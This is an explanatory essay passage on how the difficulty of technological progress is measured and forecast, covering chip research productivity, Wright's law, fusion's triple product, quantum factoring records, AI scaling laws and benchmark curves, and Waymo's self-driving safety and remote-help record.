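"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of researchers working on chips by dividing the research spending of chip companies and their equipment suppliers by the wage of highly educated workers. From 1971 to 2014 that number rose 18-fold, while the number of transistors on a chip grew at a steady rate of about 35% a year. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or about 6.8% a year.

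Chips improved steadily because companies increased their effort about as fast as the work got harder. The transistor count doubled roughly 21 times in those years, so each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before. The difficulty grew non-linearly, but much more slowly than on Novella's field, where every segment takes 100% more effort than the last.

The factor of 18 depends on which spending counts. Other industry-wide measures give factors from 8 to 26. Intel's own spending gives 347, but that figure is misleading because Intel was a tiny part of the industry in 1971. All these measures show a large fall in productivity.

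Bloom and colleagues found similar declines elsewhere. Research productivity for crop yields fell by about 5% a year. Across the whole economy, it fell by a factor of 41 between the 1930s and the early 2000s, as American research effort rose 23-fold and economic productivity grew somewhat more slowly than before. New technologies therefore did not fully make up for old ones that had run out of easy improvements.

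These results give some support to people who expect progress to slow, since companies and governments can't keep multiplying their research spending by 18. But they also show that rising difficulty didn't delay improvements in chips. A skeptic in 1971 who correctly foresaw the difficulty but assumed constant effort would have predicted much slower progress than the industry achieved.

### Costs that fall with production

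Manufacturing has its own version of the race. Wright's law, which takes its name from a 1936 study of aircraft production, relates the cost *c* of one unit to the total number *y* that manufacturers have ever made:

*c*(*y*) = *c*₁ · *y*⁻ᵅ

Here *c*₁ is the cost of the first unit. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) gives 0.32 as a typical value of *α*. At that value the cost falls by 20% each time total production doubles, so the 200th unit costs 80% as much as the 100th.

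The cost halves when total production grows about 8.6-fold, and halves again after another 8.6-fold increase, to 74 times the original amount. Each halving therefore requires far more production than the last, but it need not take longer, because production of a successful product often grows exponentially. If total production doubles every two years, the cost halves about every six years for as long as that growth lasts.

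Forecasters can predict a technology's cost from its cumulative production, using Wright's law, or extend the yearly fall in cost, using a generalized Moore's law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts made with both methods. When one predicted too much progress, the other usually did too, and by a similar amount. This makes it hard to tell from past data whether a technology gets cheaper because companies make more of it or because time passes. The answer matters if production stops growing, because Wright's law would then predict a slowdown and the generalized Moore's law would not.

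In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested how far ahead forecasters can trust a yearly trend. They collected past costs or prices for 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. For each one, they pretended to be at a past date, calculated the average yearly change over the previous five years, and extended it up to 20 years ahead. They compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with what happened.

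In the simplest version of their model, the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed amount each year plus a random shock. The average squared error of a forecast is then

*X* = (*m* − 1) / (*m* − 3) · (*τ* + *τ*² / *m*)

where *τ* is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The error is in units of the technology's usual yearly fluctuation. The term *τ* appears because random shocks add up over time. The term *τ*²/*m* appears because a small mistake about the yearly trend adds to the error every year.

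With five years of past data, *X* is 2.4 for a forecast one year ahead and 200 for one 20 years ahead. The typical error is the square root of *X*, so it grows about ninefold. Using 16 years of data would halve the typical error at 20 years. Errors in the actual data grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but they were larger throughout because good and bad years tend to come in runs.

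Farmer and Lafond applied a corrected version to solar panels, whose price had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, to 82 cents per watt of capacity in 2013. Their figures imply a central forecast of about 15 cents per watt for 2030, with a 95% range from roughly 2 cents to $1.20. They gave a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

Uncertainty about a technology's future price also makes it uncertain when the technology will reach a given price. For a forecast 17 years ahead, the typical error in the price of solar panels equaled about ten years of progress. Someone who predicted 15 cents for 2030 could have had the right trend and method and still missed the date by a decade in either direction. A single technology arriving late is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster was biased.

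Across all 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than the trend, though they had far fewer forecasts to check. This finding applies only to technologies that are already improving, because Farmer and Lafond had dropped 13 others whose costs showed no clear fall. One was nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. For several decades, experts had underestimated its cost by a factor of about three.

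### Why some designs improve slowly

McNerney and colleagues tried to explain why costs follow Wright's law and why some fall much faster than others. They modeled a technology as a set of components that affect each other. An inventor picks a component at random and tries a new version, which also changes the cost of every component that depends on it. The inventor keeps the change only if the combined cost of all the affected components falls.

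Take a technology with one component whose cost starts at 1, and suppose each attempt gives a new cost anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability. The chance of an improvement equals the current cost. Once the cost has fallen to 0.1, for example, only one attempt in ten will beat it. The average cost after *t* attempts works out to

*c*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + *t*)

The cost falls to a half after one attempt, a quarter after three, an eighth after seven and a sixteenth after 15. These halvings take one, two, four and eight attempts, doubling each time, as on Novella's football field. The doubling arises here only because a good design leaves fewer ways to improve it.

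Connections between components make the problem harder. If each change affects *d* components, a new version helps only if all their costs together come out lower. The exponent in Wright's law then becomes

*α* = 1 / (*γd*)

where *γ* measures how hard it is to improve a single component. With *γ* equal to 1 and three connected components, each halving of cost takes eight times as many attempts in total, and the cost falls by about 20% with each doubling of attempts. This matches the typical value for real products, though other combinations of *γ* and *d* would match it equally well.

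A technology improves more slowly in the long run if it has a component that nobody can change without disrupting several others. The number of components has no effect on the long-run rate. If one such component improves more slowly than the rest, it eventually accounts for most of the cost, and the technology can go a long time without progress and then improve suddenly. During such a lull, an observer could easily conclude that the technology had reached its limit.

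The model leaves out a lot. Engineers don't search at random, and they can redesign a product so that its parts depend less on each other. The model also can't explain why nuclear power became more expensive, because it assumes that inventors reject every change that raises the cost. But it gives forecasters a reason to check how many parts of a design have to change together, as well as the past trend.

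### The record of fusion research

Fusion is the usual example of a technology that never arrives. Novella attributed its delay to non-linear difficulty, writing that when confining the hot fuel, "the more you push it, the harder it gets." Researchers have published enough measurements to check this claim.

A fusion reactor would heat two forms of hydrogen until their nuclei merge and release energy. At those temperatures the fuel is a plasma, a gas of electrically charged particles. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) explains the conditions that J. D. Lawson worked out in 1955. The plasma has to be hot and dense, and it has to keep its heat for long enough.

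Lawson first compared the heat the reactions return to the plasma with the heat it radiates away. Both grow with the square of the density, so the comparison doesn't depend on density. In the most common fuel, the plasma radiates more heat than the reactions return below about 50 million degrees Celsius. Above that temperature, success depends on the density multiplied by how long the plasma holds its heat. The plasma ignites when the reactions heat it faster than it loses energy, a condition called the Lawson criterion.

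Researchers often multiply all three quantities to get a single number, the triple product:

triple product = density × temperature × confinement time

Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, list its values for decades of experiments. The machines below are all tokamaks, which use magnetic fields to hold the plasma in a ring. Temperatures are in thousands of electronvolts (keV), a unit physicists use for very hot matter.

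| Year | Machine | Triple product (keV·s/m³) |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | T-3 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| 1974 | TFR | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| 1978 | Alcator A | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| 1984 | Alcator C | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| 1991 | JET | 6.1 × 10²⁰ |
| 1995 | TFTR | 7.9 × 10²⁰ |
| 2023 | JET | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| 2039 (projected) | ITER | 7.4 × 10²¹ |

The fusion triple product rose almost 40,000-fold between 1969 and 1995. It doubled every 1.7 years on average, faster than the number of transistors on a chip doubles. This was one of the fastest sustained improvements in any technology, despite the joke that fusion is always 30 years away. No tokamak in the list has beaten the 1995 record since.

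Progress slowed before it stopped. The triple product doubled about every 1.2 years up to 1984, but only about every four years from 1984 to 1995. Novella's explanation fits this slowdown but not the whole delay. Even at the slower pace, tokamaks would have reached ITER's projected level around 2008, three decades before the date in the table.

Progress can slow because the next step needs more effort or because people put in less. For fusion, the next step needed a new machine, and the list shows little progress without one. JET's operators used their 2021 and 2023 experiments to pursue longer pulses and practice for ITER rather than to attempt the record, though they did produce more fusion energy in a single experiment than anyone had before. So the record stayed flat partly because researchers lacked a new machine and had been assigned other goals.

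A study like Bloom's would also need fusion spending for each year, which the triple product does not measure. Without spending data, the stall is consistent both with physics that turned out harder than expected and with governments that were slow to pay for a larger machine. These causes also reinforce each other, because a harder step requires a more expensive machine, and funders hesitate to pay for one that may not work.

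Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company, is one example. In a post on the company's blog, *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, Shankland (2026) writes that experts who reviewed its early plans worried mainly about one component, a new type of superconducting magnet. A large prototype worked in 2021, and investors then put in $1.8 billion. By July 2026 the company had raised $4 billion in total (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2026). On this account, a technical problem held back investment, which came quickly once the problem was solved. The company has an interest in telling the story this way, and its account can't show whether earlier funding would have produced the magnet sooner.

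### Ignition and the schedules in 2026

Researchers reached ignition by another method at the National Ignition Facility in California, which compresses a small capsule of fuel with lasers. The facility passed Lawson's physical test for ignition on August 8, 2021. In 1997 the US National Academies had set a different criterion, that the fuel release more energy than the lasers deliver. The facility met that criterion on December 5, 2022, when the fuel released 1.5 times the laser energy. The date of ignition therefore depends on which criterion is used to resolve a forecast. By April 2025 the facility's best result was 4.13 times the laser energy.

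That is still a long way from a power station. The figure leaves out the electricity needed to run the lasers, which is much greater than the energy they deliver. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that a practical plant would need a gain of about 100 with lasers, or about 20 with magnets. They add that a plant must be affordable, reliable and acceptable to the public, and that these requirements matter as much as energy gain. Many private companies have chosen designs with a lower triple product because they expect them to be cheaper to build.

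The triple product also becomes a poor measure of progress at this stage. The laser facility's best shots have a lower triple product than some weaker ones, because fuel that burns well blows itself apart sooner.

Seven members, including the European Union, China and the United States, are building ITER, the largest tokamak project, in France. In July 2026 World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported that workers had installed the sixth of nine sections of its plasma chamber almost six months ahead of schedule. ITER had announced this new schedule in 2024. According to Xinhua's *La Chine s'impose comme l'un des leaders mondiaux de la fusion* (2026), scientific operation should begin in the mid-2030s.

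Commonwealth Fusion Systems expects to be earlier. In August 2026 Shankland wrote that its test machine, SPARC, would start up "in coming months" and later produce more energy than it takes to sustain the reaction. Wurzel and Hsu had listed SPARC for 2027. In *Less Than 10 Years?*, the technology writer Tyler August (2026) reported that the company had applied to connect a power plant to the grid in the 2030s. These are promises, but SPARC's target is easy to check.

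### How the choice of unit changes the answer

The formulas at the start of this section refer to "equal steps", and the finding about computer chips depends on which steps are counted as equal. Bloom and colleagues counted each doubling of chip density as one step. A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* found it odd to make exponential growth the baseline. Chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so the latest doubling added far more transistors than the first, and the commentator was not surprised that it took more researchers.

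Counting transistors instead of doublings reverses the conclusion. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors added per researcher rose more than 100,000-fold. Bloom and colleagues accept that their result depends on the unit and say that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Their unit is reasonable for economists, who care about percentage growth, but the right unit for a forecaster is the quantity that was promised.

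Brooks gives an example from quantum computing in his 2026 scorecard. In 1994 Peter Shor published a method that a quantum computer could use to find the prime factors of large numbers. Much of the internet's security relies on this being difficult. In 2001 researchers at IBM used a quantum computer to factor 15, which has four binary digits, or bits. By late 2024 the record was a 35-bit number, while the smallest numbers commonly used for security have 1,024 bits.

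Brooks noted that each extra bit doubles the size of the number, so progress had been "quite exponential", with 31 doublings in 23 years. He then estimated that it could take another 500 years to reach 1,024 bits. His own figures give a longer wait. At 31 bits in 23 years, the remaining 989 bits would take

989 × 23 / 31 = 734 years

The same two records also support a date seven centuries earlier. The number of bits grew from 4 to 35, almost a factor of nine. If it keeps growing by the same *factor* every 23 years instead of by the same *amount*, quantum computers will reach 1,024 bits in about 36 years, or around 2060. Two measurements aren't enough to tell which of these curves is right.

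Both calculations may also use the wrong measure. Brooks explains that quantum computers accumulate errors as they run, while Shor's method assumes none. Engineers can correct the errors, but this slows the machines down and causes other problems. If error correction is the main obstacle, the largest number anyone has factored will stay small while engineers reduce error rates, and could rise quickly once a machine can run the method reliably. A forecaster would do better to track error rates and the number of error-corrected bits a machine can hold.

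This objection weakens the 730-year estimate but doesn't imply an early date. Brooks doubts that a new method of error correction could be invented, tested and put into large-scale production within ten years. His doubt is a better reason for caution than the count of bits because it concerns the actual obstacle.

### Computing power and AI

AI developers have a counterpart to Wright's law. A scaling law is an equation that relates a model's errors to the resources that went into training it. For a language model, the error measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, and a common form of the equation is

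*L*(*C*) = *L*₀ + *b* · *C*⁻ᵝ

Here *C* is the amount of computing used in training, *L*₀ is the error that would remain with unlimited computing, and *b* and *β* are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. The exponent *β* is usually small, so reducing the error takes a large increase in computing.

Suppose *β* is 0.05. Cutting the avoidable part of the error by 10% then takes about eight times as much computing, and the next 10% cut multiplies that by about eight again. Cutting the avoidable error in half takes about a million times as much computing as at the start. By this measure, AI has steeply non-linear difficulty, and a skeptic could reasonably expect progress to stall.

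Whether it does depends on how fast the resources grow. Developers can buy more computing and find better algorithms, which get the same result from less computing, and the two gains multiply. If developers use four times as much computing every year and better algorithms double the value of each unit, the effective amount of computing grows eightfold each year. In the example above, that is enough for one 10% cut every year. If spending stopped growing and only the algorithms kept improving, each cut would take about three years.

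AI has so far resembled chips more than fusion, because companies have increased their effort fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. In fusion, for decades nobody built a tokamak to beat the old record. The main risk to current trends is therefore a shortage of money, electricity or chips, which would slow AI even if the underlying problem had not changed. People would probably take the slowdown as proof that the technology had reached its limit.

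A small fall in prediction error can also matter more than it seems. The scaling law doesn't directly predict the abilities people care about, such as writing a working program or answering a medical question. A modest improvement in error may barely affect one ability but greatly improve another.

### Why steady progress looks slow and then sudden

Most people follow AI through benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which systems get a percentage score. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, warns that these scores do not rise in a straight line over time. A simple model shows why. Let *A* be a system's ability and *D* the difficulty of the tasks, on the same scale. A standard formula for the share of tasks it solves is

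*s* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*A* − *D*)))

Suppose ability starts five units below the difficulty of the tasks and rises by exactly one unit a year.

| Year | Ability minus difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0.7% |
| 1 | −4 | 1.8% |
| 2 | −3 | 4.7% |
| 3 | −2 | 12% |
| 4 | −1 | 27% |
| 5 | 0 | 50% |
| 6 | 1 | 73% |
| 7 | 2 | 88% |
| 8 | 3 | 95% |
| 9 | 4 | 98% |

Ability rises at the same rate throughout, but the score rises unevenly. In year 2 it has just gone up by about three points. Someone who extends that gain in a straight line would expect the system to take about 15 more years to solve half the tasks, but it takes only three more years. In year 9 the score again rises by only three points, and an observer might think progress had nearly stopped.

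A percentage score can therefore mislead people in both directions. Early in the curve, it leads to forecasts that are too late, and in the middle it makes progress look like a sudden breakthrough. Near the top, each remaining point takes longer than the last, as on Novella's football field. The curve's shape depends on the benchmark, and the score climbs more gradually if some tasks are much harder than others.

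Extrapolating a whole field's progress in a straight line can also produce dates that are too late. Erdil recalls that in 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how much of the distance to human-level ability their field had covered in the previous 20 years. Hanson extended their answers and concluded that the rest would take a century or longer. His conclusion assumes that progress would continue at the same rate and that the experts knew the total distance, which they were in no position to judge.

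Erdil thinks that extending past trends works fairly well for tasks AI can already do to some degree, but poorly for tasks it can't do at all, because a score that has stayed near zero has no trend to extend. For those tasks he prefers to estimate the difficulty directly, using the human brain as proof that a solution exists. He puts the brain's computing power at about 10¹⁵ operations per second, which comes to about 10²⁴ operations over a person's first 30 years. Developers had already trained models with that much computation by 2025, so he concluded that they still lacked a learning algorithm as good as the brain's.

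Nobody knows how much computing it will take to find one. Erdil assumed that the total lies somewhere between what people had already spent, perhaps 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ operations, and 10⁴⁵, an upper limit on what evolution could have used. He treated every tenfold increase within that range as equally likely to be enough. He also expected the total spent to grow about 1,000-fold by the end of the decade, which covers three tenfold increases out of the remaining 15 to 19. This gives a chance of up to

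3 / 15 = 20%

He halved this to 10% to allow for doubts about the model. He then argued that the true chance of human-level AI by 2030 was significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power in training and use.

The result depends heavily on the upper limit. If the search needed at most 10³⁵ operations, the same 1,000-fold increase would cover three of the five remaining steps, and the chance would be 60% before any allowance for doubt. Evolution was not directed at producing intelligence and had no engineers to guide it, so the true requirement could be far below 10⁴⁵. Erdil's method makes the uncertainty about difficulty explicit, but it can't determine the true requirement, which is needed to settle the date.

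## Self-driving cars: from demonstration to reliable service

Most of the work on self-driving cars came after engineers had shown that a car could drive itself. A taxi service has to succeed on nearly every trip, for years, among people who never agreed to take part, while a demonstration has to succeed only once, on a route the engineers chose.

### Early demonstrations and missed dates

In 1986 a truck from Carnegie Mellon University drove itself on roads. A year later the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns tested a van full of computers that drove itself along about 20 kilometers of empty autobahn at up to 96 kilometers an hour. In November 2007 DARPA held its Urban Challenge on a 60-mile course through the streets of a disused air base, with human drivers providing traffic. Six of the eleven finalists completed the course.

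Google's project, which later became the company Waymo, soon did the same on public streets. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that a friend on the project had taken him for a ride around Palo Alto in about 2014. The car drove perfectly, and Karpathy thought a product was very close.

Executives thought so too, or at least said so.

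| Speaker | Date | Promise | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google | September 2012 | Ordinary people can experience self-driving cars | 2017 |
| Carlos Ghosn, Nissan | August 2013 | Several self-driving models ready for the market | 2020 |
| Mark Fields, Ford | August 2016 | Mass-produced robotaxis with no steering wheel | 2021 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft | September 2016 | Self-driving cars provide most Lyft rides | 2021 |
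| Elon Musk, Tesla | October 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 |
| John Krafcik, Waymo | March 2018 | Up to 20,000 new cars, enough for a million trips a day | About 2022 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | 2020 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | January 2021 | Teslas drive themselves more reliably than people do | End of 2021 |

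Brin came closest. In 2017 Waymo began giving rides to selected families near Phoenix, though with an employee behind the wheel. The others clearly missed their dates. Brooks keeps a similar list of 20 predictions that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and in January 2026 he found that none had come true, even late.

### The march of nines

Karpathy explained the delay to Patel as a "march of nines". A nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate, so a system that works 90% of the time has one nine, and one that works 99% of the time has two. In his experience, every nine takes the same amount of work. If *f* is the failure rate and *a* is the work needed for one nine, the total work is

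*E* = *a* · (−log₁₀ *f*)

A demonstration that works 90% of the time is therefore one fifth of the way to 99.999%, though a spectator will probably guess that it is much closer.

People often misquote Karpathy as saying that each nine takes as much work as all the earlier ones together. That rule is far more pessimistic, because the total work would double with every nine, much as it does in Novella's football field analogy.

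| Nines | Success rate | Total work if every nine costs the same | Total work if each nine costs as much as all earlier ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 99% | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 99.999% | 5 | 16 |
| 8 | 99.999999% | 8 | 128 |

Suppose the first nine takes two years. Under Karpathy's rule, five nines take ten years and eight take 16. Under the misquoted rule, five nines take 32 years and eight take 256. The two rules agree for the first two nines, so progress up to that point can't show which one applies.

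Karpathy's rule is an engineer's impression, and he didn't claim to have measured it. He was unsure whether his team at Tesla had gone through two or three nines in five years. The rule also needs a unit, such as miles or trips, because a car that succeeds on 99% of its miles will fail on a much larger share of its trips.

### How small error rates add up

The chances of success multiply over the steps of a task, just as they do over the stages of a plan. With 100 steps that each succeed 99% or 99.9% of the time, the chances of finishing without an error are

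0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37

0.999¹⁰⁰ = 0.90

Raising a system's success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% can turn one that usually fails at a long task into one that usually succeeds. At 99%, the system has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps, and at 99.9% the task can be 693 steps long. Each additional nine lets a system complete tasks about ten times as long at the same odds, which is one reason researchers measure AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete.

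The calculation assumes that errors are independent and never corrected. If a system detects and corrects nine out of ten errors, a 99% success rate per step effectively becomes 99.9%, and the system finishes 90% of the 100-step tasks. A car can correct a wrong turn, but it cannot undo hitting a pedestrian.

### The long tail

Drivers meet a huge variety of situations that are each rare but together common, which engineers call the long tail. For example, in late 2025 Brooks watched an empty Waymo outside his house in San Francisco try three times to squeeze past a delivery truck with a nine-foot load sticking out of the back. He stood in front of the car to stop it.

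A made-up example shows why rare situations are so hard to deal with. Suppose 10 kinds of odd situation each occur once every 1,000 miles, 100 kinds once every 10,000 miles, 1,000 kinds once every 100,000 miles, and 10,000 kinds once every million miles. Each group then produces one odd situation every 100 miles. Once engineers solve the first 10 kinds, the car can handle a quarter of the odd situations it meets. To cover the next quarter, they have to solve 100 kinds, and test cars have to drive ten times as far to find them.

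If engineers had to handle every situation separately, each nine would take far more work than the last, and even the misquoted rule would be too optimistic. Karpathy's rule can hold only if a solution to one situation also works for many others, or if the fleet grows quickly enough to encounter rare situations often. Waymo's large fleet drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, according to state utilities regulator data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). At that pace, the fleet encounters a one-in-a-million-miles situation about 33 times a quarter.

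### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

The rarest failures are also the hardest to measure. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. In 2013 Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, a rate per mile of

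*F* = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸

Suppose self-driving cars were exactly as deadly as that. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death would be (1 − *F*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the cars are safer, this chance must be no more than 5%, so

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *F*) ≈ 275 million miles

To compare their death rate with that of human drivers, a hundred self-driving cars would have to drive day and night at 25 miles an hour for twelve and a half years, or about 275 million miles, without a death. If one person died, they would have to drive about 435 million miles. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

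Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove safety by test driving before they launched a service. Waymo launched without that proof, in small areas, and collected the miles from its service. By the end of June 2026, it had driven 271 million miles with nobody behind the wheel: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. It has since passed 275 million miles, the distance the RAND calculation requires without a death. But in January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, killing one person. The calculation counts deaths regardless of fault, so Waymo has not yet driven far enough to pass this test.

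### Waymo's crash record

Less severe crashes are now frequent enough to compare. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing an injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, a difference of 841 crashes. For crashes causing a serious injury or worse, it calculates a 95% reduction, or 55 fewer crashes, which implies about three for Waymo and about 58 for human drivers.

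Companies have an interest in reporting favorable figures, but an independent study also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, examined crashes serious enough to report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo had 1.28 of these crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. The study covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, so it includes only about 64 Waymo crashes.

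The results varied a lot between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) notes that the rate was higher in Austin, but Waymo had driven little there by 2024, so that result may be chance. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also point out that the cars use only urban roads Waymo has already mapped. The record is good evidence that Waymo drives more safely than people where it operates, but weak evidence that it would do so elsewhere.

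### Remote help

Waymo's cars still depend on remote staff. In the third quarter of 2026, they stopped for help 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in California, or about once every 200 miles, according to the regulator. In January, Brooks had written that people believed remote helpers intervened every few miles. The regulator's figure is far lower, although a count of stops may miss help that a car receives while moving. The rate was the same in the second quarter, so the cars did not improve on this measure between the two quarters.

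How many nines Waymo has therefore depends on what counts as a failure.

| Failure | Waymo's rate | Nines per mile |
|---|---|---|
| Stop for remote help, California, summer 2026 | 4.9 per thousand miles | 2.3 |
| Any contact, however minor, California, summer 2026 | 6.0 per million miles | 5.2 |
| Crash reportable to the police, 2021–2024 | 1.28 per million miles | 5.9 |
| Serious injury or worse, through June 2026 | About 1 per 90 million miles | 8.0 |

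Human drivers have 5.4 nines for police-reportable crashes, and Waymo's 68% lower crash rate adds half a nine. The gap between the first and last rows also helps explain how the service works. When a car can't handle a situation, it can usually stop and wait for help, which causes a delay but avoids a possible crash.

Having self-driving cars wait for remote help works only when few of them need it at once. On December 20, 2025, a widespread power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker that it was safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked intersections until Waymo paused the service.

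If half of those crossings had produced a request, Waymo would have received 3,500 in one city, twice the number of times its cars stopped for help on an average day in all of California the following summer. Engineers who plan for cars to fail independently will have too few helpers when one cause affects every car. Waymo responded by updating its software so that cars would rely less on confirmation during outages. Brooks considered the confirmation check a debugging feature that Waymo should have made unnecessary before deploying so many cars.

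### Freeways

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public only in late 2025, although Dickmanns's van had driven on a freeway in 1987 and freeways look easier than city streets because they have no pedestrians or traffic lights. Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* that Waymo stopped the rides in May 2026, after several cars had driven into sections closed for construction, and resumed them at the end of July.

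On November 5, three Waymo cars entered another construction zone, on Highway 101 south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's motor vehicle department banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every city where it offered them, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). The company said nobody was hurt in the construction zone and its cars hit nothing.

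The second set of incidents is more worrying than the first because Waymo had more than two months to correct the problem, yet its cars made a similar mistake about three months after returning. Construction zones also aren't especially rare. Because every car runs much the same software, one weakness can send three cars into the same closure.

### The size of the industry in late 2026

Waymo operated in 15 US cities in November 2026, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Its cars gave about 357,000 rides a week in California in September, about 50% more than a year earlier. But Waymo also bears the cost of miles driven without a passenger, which made up 47.9% of its cars' miles in the state that quarter, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter.

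Waymo has about 4,000 cars and reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). In 2018, Krafcik set the same target for about 2022, so Waymo will be roughly five years late if it reaches 20,000 cars by the new date. It is much further from his other target of a million trips a day, since its California service provides about 51,000.

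Waymo's American competitors have done worse:

- **Cruise**, which General Motors owned, was the first to run a regular driverless service in downtown San Francisco. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, and Cruise was not fully open about what had happened. General Motors suspended the service that year and closed it in December 2024.
- **Zoox**, which Amazon owns, uses vehicles with no steering wheel. In August 2026 Brooks wrote that its area in San Francisco was still much smaller than Waymo's and that the service was not really available to the public.
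- **Tesla** started a service in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars and an employee in the front seat of each. Musk said in October that it would have 500 there by the end of the year, then in November that the fleet would double, which meant about 60. In August 2026 Brooks still refused to count Tesla's taxis as driverless, because employees rode in them or followed in another car.

### Whether Waymo has kept the original promise

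Brooks argues that Waymo's taxi service does not deliver what people meant by self-driving cars when he made his predictions in 2018. They expected to own a car that would drive wherever they asked with no further human control. Brooks counts three groups of workers who keep Waymo's service running. Customer agents take calls from passengers. Remote staff give the cars instructions, such as to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. Gig workers earn about $20 each time they shut a door that a passenger left open or fix some other small problem.

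Karpathy partly agrees. He told Patel that companies had moved the person "to somewhere where you can't see them", though he admitted he didn't know how Waymo's system worked. He also thought the service was not yet economical, and that self-driving would not be finished until people no longer needed a driver's license.

Someone who thinks Waymo has largely kept the promise can point to how little of the driving its remote workers do. If each remote stop takes a worker ten minutes, the 161,824 stops in California in the third quarter took about 27,000 hours. Human drivers averaging 15 miles an hour would have needed 2.2 million hours to cover the same distance as Waymo's cars. Remote help would then take only about 1% as much labor as driving, though the true figure could be several times higher once idle staff and street crews are counted.

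The disagreement is mostly about which promise to judge. Waymo has built a taxi that needs no driver and crashes less often than human drivers do, which was the hard technical part of what companies promised. No company has delivered a private car that can drive itself anywhere, or the promised million robotaxis. Brooks is right that companies have delivered less than they promised, but his objection to remote helpers is weaker now that there are figures on how often they step in.

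### Christiano's bets

In 2016, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped develop a way to train AI using human feedback, bet at even odds that the public would be able to hail self-driving cars in ten American cities by July 2023. He gave this a probability of 60%. He made about a dozen such bets and lost them, because only Phoenix clearly met the condition by the deadline.

He later decided that 30 to 40% would have been a better estimate, but that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. In 2023 he made a new forecast, giving even odds of reaching ten of the 50 largest cities by around the start of 2026. Waymo had five cities at the end of 2025 and 15 by November 2026, so the milestone probably came only months after that date. His original forecast had allowed seven years for what took about ten.

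Christiano's experience doesn't fit the usual story that everyone was too optimistic about self-driving cars. Most people he spoke to in technology and academia thought 50% was too high, and three who worked on self-driving cars thought it was crazy. This was a small group and he was recalling it years later, but it suggests that the executives' promises did not reflect what engineers believed. By contrast, when he gave transformative AI about a 30% chance by July 2033 in 2023, the researchers he most respected in the field thought that was too low.

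The delay in self-driving is some evidence about AI in general, but how much depends on what else could have caused it. Suppose a reader in 2016 thought there was a 50% chance that the need for reliability would hold back nearly every use of AI for years. If so, the chance of missing the ten-city date was 80%. If not, it was still 50%, because regulation, a pandemic or some difficulty peculiar to driving could also cause a delay. After the miss, the reader's estimate should be

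0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.62

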